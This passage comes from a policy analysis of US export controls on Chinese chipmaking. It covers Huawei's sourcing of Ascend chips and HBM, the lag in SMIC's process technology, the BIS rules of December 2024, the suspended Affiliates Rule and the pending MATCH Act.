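As early as 2015, a Chinese government roadmap called for domestic toolmakers to supply half the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre processes by 2020, and for a Chinese EUV machine by 2030. Allen also points to solar cells, where China came to dominate both the cells and the machines that make them without any US export controls.

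Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023 by CSIS's count, or 15% according to the research firm Bernstein. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the controls caused the boom. However, stockpiling of foreign machines may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones. The figures also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and are the companies most relevant to SemiAnalysis's argument.

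Chinese toolmakers have improved since then. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid, 2026) cites a February 2026 American Affairs analysis that found the sector more mature than seemed plausible a few years earlier. This does not establish how much the controls contributed to the improvement. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends that Washington combine them with sustained investment at home. Beijing hardly needs more motivation to support Chinese toolmakers. Further tightening would probably help them mainly by bringing them customers, because Chinese fabs that cannot buy foreign machines may order from Naura or AMEC instead.

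### Where Huawei's AI chips came from

The case for accepting these costs depends on how much Chinese AI relies on imported chipmaking equipment. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues said that Huawei had obtained relatively few chips from TSMC compared with SMIC's production. Eleven months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated instead that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon, cut from a wafer, that carry the circuits) from TSMC. Without this stock, they wrote, Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower.

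According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei got TSMC's wafers through the chip designer Sophgo and its affiliate Bitmain, among others. Sophgo denied acting for Huawei, and American Affairs doubts that TSMC could easily have known whom the design was for. In any case, there was a major gap in the checks on TSMC's customers, which no rule about selling chipmaking machines to China would have closed.

The 2025 study estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. It also forecast that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck, because its capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and AI chips would need only a modest share of that. The existing controls had evidently not stopped SMIC from expanding.

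The scarce part was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip quickly enough to keep it working. China had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in December 2024, after BIS announced its HBM controls but before companies had to comply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected the foreign stock to run out by the end of 2025. They expected the DRAM maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks per chip, so Huawei's output would fall sharply. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million.

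Those 2026 numbers are forecasts and assume no smuggling, but they change which remedies look most useful. "Fab Whack-A-Mole" does not discuss HBM, and it treats CXMT mainly as an example of a company that avoided a badly drawn limit. A year later, Huawei's AI chips depended on CXMT. CXMT was still not on the Entity List and could buy machines from Japan that make the vertical connections through an HBM stack. Allied controls on those machines would restrict Chinese AI more directly than another ban on equipment for SMIC.

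The timing of export controls may matter as much as their coverage. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, a discussion introduced by Welch and Schneider (2024), Patel and Allen considered whether Chinese stockpiling had already made the December 2024 rules partly obsolete. Monthly updates would help only if they took effect immediately and had not been leaking for months beforehand.

### Has the gap in chip technology lasted?

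The five-year lag that SemiAnalysis credited to the controls has not closed. In June 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) presented a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, which SMIC makes on N+3, its newest 7-nanometre-class process. The chip's finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 in Intel's latest processors, but Ahmad and Wagner call this a "cherry picked metric" because wire spacing is only one part of a process.

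Density, the number of transistors in a given area, is a better measure. Notebookcheck reported that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 108 million for TSMC's older N6 process. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that N+3 trails Intel's process by 38%. The rival analysis firm TechInsights, quoted in heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, found N+3 well behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. TSMC shipped its 5-nanometre process in 2020, so by density SMIC was still about six years behind.

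SMIC reached this density without EUV machines by using older lithography to build up each fine pattern in several steps, which adds cost and leaves less room for error. As a result, the Kirin chip lags Apple's in speed and efficiency, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026). Apple's small, power-saving cores are 20% faster than the Kirin's largest core on integer calculations, and they use 1 watt where the Kirin uses 4.5.

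Much of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from the lack of EUV. Under US pressure, the Dutch government cancelled SMIC's export licence for an EUV machine in 2019, and no buyer in China may receive one. This gives some support to SemiAnalysis's preference for country-wide rules over judgements about individual fabs. Huxiu says that Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, has a licence to use SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes. That also supports country-wide rules, because it means one more company can now make advanced chips.

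Patel and colleagues' other premise was that China already had enough chips for the world's largest AI training cluster. The count was plausible, since Huawei shipped five times as many Ascend chips in 2024 as there were chips in the largest American clusters. But a training cluster also needs chips and software that work well together. By September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues were reporting that Huawei's chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, and that compute was the biggest obstacle to further progress.

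Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projected the ratio of the compute the United States would have in 2030 to the compute Chinese firms could use, under a strict policy and a looser one. The strict policy would end exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, stop smuggling and restrict Chinese use of foreign datacentres. The looser policy would let Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies.

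| US lead in compute, 2030 | China fails to scale up chip production | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Looser US policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict US policy | 17 times | 5 times |

Neither policy covers chipmaking equipment, but equipment controls could affect whether China succeeds in scaling up production. By these projections, China's failure to do so would add far more to the American lead under the strict policy than under the looser one. So Washington would gain much less from tighter equipment controls, for the same cost, if it let Chinese companies buy or rent American compute.

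## What did governments do next, and did the report influence them?

On 4 December 2024, five weeks after SemiAnalysis published "Fab Whack-A-Mole", John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP (2024), cited it in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complaining about export rules that BIS had issued two days earlier. The citation, in one of the letter's eight footnotes, supports only the claim that SMIC had used a wafer bridge to join a tightly restricted fab to a less restricted one. Moolenaar added that SMIC "could easily" use such a link to move sensitive US technology in breach of export law, but he did not say that it had. He did not use the report's $7.3 billion estimate or its argument about compute.

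The letter proves that someone in Congress read the report, but it is weak evidence that the report changed policy. BIS added Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn to the Entity List on 2 December, but Moolenaar's committee had asked for that on 16 October, 12 days before the report appeared. BIS did not add Pengjin, the gallium nitride startup in the report's Shenzhen example, in December.

Five weeks was also little time to change the rules. In the discussion introduced by Welch and Schneider, Gregory Allen of CSIS said that negotiating with US agencies, industry and allies left a full year between updates, so BIS had probably settled most of the text before October. BIS referred to "substantial open source and unclassified information" on China's response to the controls, including the construction of extra fabs as alternate suppliers, but did not name its sources. If SemiAnalysis influenced any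 part of the rules, it was most likely a provision on connected fabs. Even that concern may not have come from the report, since Moolenaar wrote that "we have long known this is a problem".

### The rules of 2 December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued two rules together. One of them, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), added 140 organisations, including Naura and SiCarrier. Most were Chinese toolmakers, their suppliers and their subsidiaries.

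Some of the reasons BIS gave support the report's central claim. BIS found that a SMIC research company in Shanghai and a chip innovation centre in Beijing had acquired, or tried to acquire, American tools or components that might support advanced production at listed companies' fabs. It added four related makers of test equipment because they might divert American goods to listed firms. It said Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn posed a "significant risk" of contributing to Huawei's efforts, but did not say that Huawei owned or controlled them.

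The companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), created two new versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule:

- One applies to certain advanced machines going to any buyer in China.
- The other applies to a wider range of chipmaking equipment going to organisations that BIS marked with "footnote 5" on the Entity List.

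The law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), counts 16 footnote 5 organisations, including several SMIC companies, PXW, SwaySure and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua. Nine of the 16 were new to the Entity List.

Both versions can cover a foreign machine that contains even one chip made with American equipment, because that chip makes the machine count as a product of US technology. BIS presumes that every chip was made this way, because American equipment is so common in the world's fabs. BIS also removed the de minimis threshold for the same machines and buyers when the machine contains a US-origin chip. "Fab Whack-A-Mole" had asked Washington to consider a 0% threshold for Huawei's fab network, and BIS adopted one for part of that network.

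Suppose Lam builds a $10 million etching machine at its Malaysian factory to sell to SwaySure, and the machine contains $1 million of controlled American content, including one control chip. Before December 2024, Lam could have shipped it without a licence if no US person took part, because the 10% share was below the threshold. The new rules require a licence, which closed much of the gap that the report had illustrated with Lam's factory. But Tokyo Electron still needs no American licence to ship a similar machine from Japan.

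BIS exempted a list of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, reasoning that their governments belonged to international export control agreements and could restrict the important equipment themselves. The exemption covers exports from those countries, but only part of what their companies ship from elsewhere, so Tokyo Electron may need an American licence for some machines leaving Malaysia. Patel called the exemption one of two main workarounds, because he expected Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own versions of the controls months later. The gap was large, since ASML and Tokyo Electron sold over five times as much to listed Chinese companies in 2024 as the three American toolmakers did.

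BIS also delayed enforcement of the footnote 5 rule and the new HBM controls until 31 December. On the day of the announcement, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk predicted that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays. SemiAnalysis's later estimate of Samsung's December deliveries supports his prediction.

### Bridges, tunnels and restricted fabs

The rule added eight "red flags", circumstances that a seller must investigate before shipping. One concerns a fab joined to an advanced fab by "a bridge, tunnel, or other connection". The seller must treat the two buildings as a single advanced fab unless BIS has issued an advisory opinion that the second building's process is not advanced. For SMIC's connected pair, sellers could no longer rely on a signed statement that the second building made only older chips.

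Moolenaar called the provision a new loophole. The provision is stricter than the earlier rule, so his objection makes sense only as a criticism of the advisory opinions. BIS would judge the second building by its production process, so a building with a genuine 28-nanometre line might pass even if SMIC also sent advanced wafers there for one etching step.

Patel said the rules had not fully addressed the wafer bridge. Allen replied that BIS had at least acknowledged the problem, although he thought the wording applied only where equipment could definitely serve both buildings. The wording does not cover neighbours without a physical link, such as Pengjin and PXW.

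Other red flags could apply to those neighbours. A seller must investigate when a fab orders advanced equipment that its stated technology doesn't require, as Pengjin might. It must also investigate a new customer that shares senior managers or lead engineers with a listed company, or that wants a machine designed for a customer now on the list. These warnings are useful, but they rely on toolmakers to question their own orders.

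BIS also created an exception for "restricted fabrication facilities", which are fabs on the Entity List that do not currently make advanced chips. If a fab's entry on the list mentions the exception, the fab can buy certain older types of equipment without a separate licence for each sale. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the machine is not making advanced chips. Only one company, Wuhan Xinxin, qualified at first, but BIS expected 306 installation reports a year.

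The Select Committee on the CCP called this "yet another list-based approach". Moolenaar found it confusing that BIS would judge individual fabs when Chinese companies were already getting around judgements about individual firms. The reports give BIS more information than the end-use statements did, but that information comes from companies that profit from the sales.

He also objected to the different licensing policies for SMIC's companies and for the Huawei-linked fabs. These exceptions vary in importance:

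- For the SMIC parent company, BIS presumes refusal except for equipment going to fabs that use 200-millimetre wafers. Chipmakers use larger wafers for advanced chips, so this exception matters little.
- For SwaySure and Pengxinxu, BIS considers applications for everything outside the most advanced categories case by case. This matters more, because an advanced line also needs many ordinary machines.
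- For SiEn, BIS presumes refusal for all equipment.

Patel said BIS had changed little for SMIC beyond its original Beijing fab. He understated the changes, since BIS adopted a presumption of refusal for the parent company and three subsidiaries and tightened its policy for seven other SMIC companies. But he was speaking on the day the rules came out, and his main complaint holds. SMIC's fabs built since 2022 faced only end-use controls, because SMIC said they made chips at 28 nanometres and above.

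BIS left CXMT off the Entity List as well, but it dropped the half-pitch test that had let the company's process escape the controls. Under the new test, DRAM counted as advanced if its memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS said it wanted to prevent future workarounds without changing the current effect of the controls. The thresholds that House investigators quoted in 2025 cover more chips than these.

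### Should BIS wait for proof?

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had calibrated the controls to restrict advanced chips without much disruption to global supply chains, and conceded that calibrated controls are more complex than broad ones. Allen saw the problem as speed, because Chinese customers and their suppliers looked for gaps all year while the government updated its rules once.

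Patel cited a Financial Times report that officials were unsure whether some Huawei plants would make advanced chips because the plants were not yet operating. He thought the officials misunderstood how fabs work. Chipmakers buy most of their equipment before they sell any of the chips it makes. TSMC, for example, would spend much of 2025 buying machines for 2-nanometre chips that would not appear until 2026. If BIS waited for the chips, it would act after the machines had arrived.

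Allen compared this to the difference between a criminal trial and a security clearance. A court needs proof that someone is a spy, but an agency can withdraw a clearance on suspicion. He said BIS treated Huawei's fabs like defendants. That is slightly unfair, because the Entity List allows BIS to act on a significant risk. BIS used that standard for Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn. BIS had the legal power to list more fabs early but used it sparingly.

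### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS tried a more general solution to the problem of unlisted subsidiaries. Its Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions on listed companies to any firm that is at least 50% owned by them, so BIS no longer has to name each subsidiary. For example, if SMIC owns 60% of a new fab, SMIC's restrictions apply to the fab from the day it opens.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension.

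Even in force, the rule might miss the fabs that most concerned SemiAnalysis. Suppose the city of Shenzhen's investment group owns all of a new chipmaker, and Huawei supplies the engineers, the process and the orders. Huawei's listing would not cover the chipmaker because Huawei owns no shares in it, and neither does PXW, a listed sister company. The rule extends restrictions from a listed owner to the companies it owns, so it would cover the new chipmaker only if BIS listed the investment group itself. That would also restrict every other company in which the group holds at least half the shares, including those with no connection to Huawei.

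The rule would work much better for SMIC than for Huawei, because SMIC's ties to its unlisted affiliates are ordinary corporate ownership. BIS can still list Huawei's partners one by one, as it did in December 2024, but the report criticised that method.

### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act of 2026, comes closer to SemiAnalysis's proposals than the BIS rules do. It would cover fabs by company, naming Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, so a toolmaker would not need to work out which of two connected SMIC buildings made advanced chips. The bill would also extend to CXMT, which Huawei now depends on for HBM. But it would still be unclear whether a fab owned by Shenzhen counts as Huawei's.

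In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described the bill as banning both the sale and servicing of ASML's machines in China. Negotiators have since softened the servicing ban, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, so that ASML and other companies would need US government permission to service restricted machines there. How much this requirement slows existing Chinese production would depend on how often the government grants permission.

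The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with the American ones. If they did not, their companies would face penalties and limits on market access, according to a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Japan and the Netherlands would lose much of the freedom that BIS left them in 2024.

Supporters are trying to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) summarises the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense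 Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill.

Congress had not held its final vote on the defence bill by 5 December, but leaders hoped to hold it before the holidays. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act has a good chance of passing if it stays in the bill. It could still be removed. Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a chip export measure from the previous year's bill.

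European governments object mainly to how Washington would impose the controls. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, and the Dutch government called the bill an unacceptable extension of American jurisdiction. Senator Pete Ricketts, who is leading the effort, replied that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from developing its own chip industry, but he did not answer the complaint about consultation. A senior European official said that the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative.

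ASML has the most to lose. China accounts for about 20% of its sales, and IO+ put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan estimates that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. If China's share would otherwise stay near 20%, that implies ASML would keep or replace about half of its Chinese business. It is unclear how China would respond, but Beijing answered earlier US controls by cutting off rare earths.

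The bill's resemblance to "Fab Whack-A-Mole" is not evidence that the report influenced it, because others were making similar arguments. Lofgren and Padilla had urged Washington to align export controls with allies before SemiAnalysis published the report, and Allen argued against half measures a month after it.

### Recommendations and outcomes

| Recommendation in "Fab Whack-A-Mole" | Position on 5 December 2026 |
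|---|---|
| Expand the Entity List and update it monthly | Partly adopted: 140 additions in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule, which would cover majority-owned firms automatically, is suspended until 10 January 2027. |
| Treat Chinese fabs as interchangeable | Partly adopted: sellers must presume that physically connected buildings are one fab. Company-wide coverage is pending in the MATCH Act. |
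| Repeat inspections | Limited step: sellers must confirm each year how fabs use machines bought under the exception for restricted fabs. |
| Get allies to match limits on sales and servicing | Pending in the MATCH Act, with 150 days to align and a permission system for servicing. |
| Consider a 0% de minimis threshold for Huawei's network | Partly adopted: it applies to machines with a US-origin chip going to 16 organisations, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. |
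| Tighten controls on critical components | Partly adopted: BIS listed many Chinese toolmakers and required licences for parts used in more types of Chinese equipment. |
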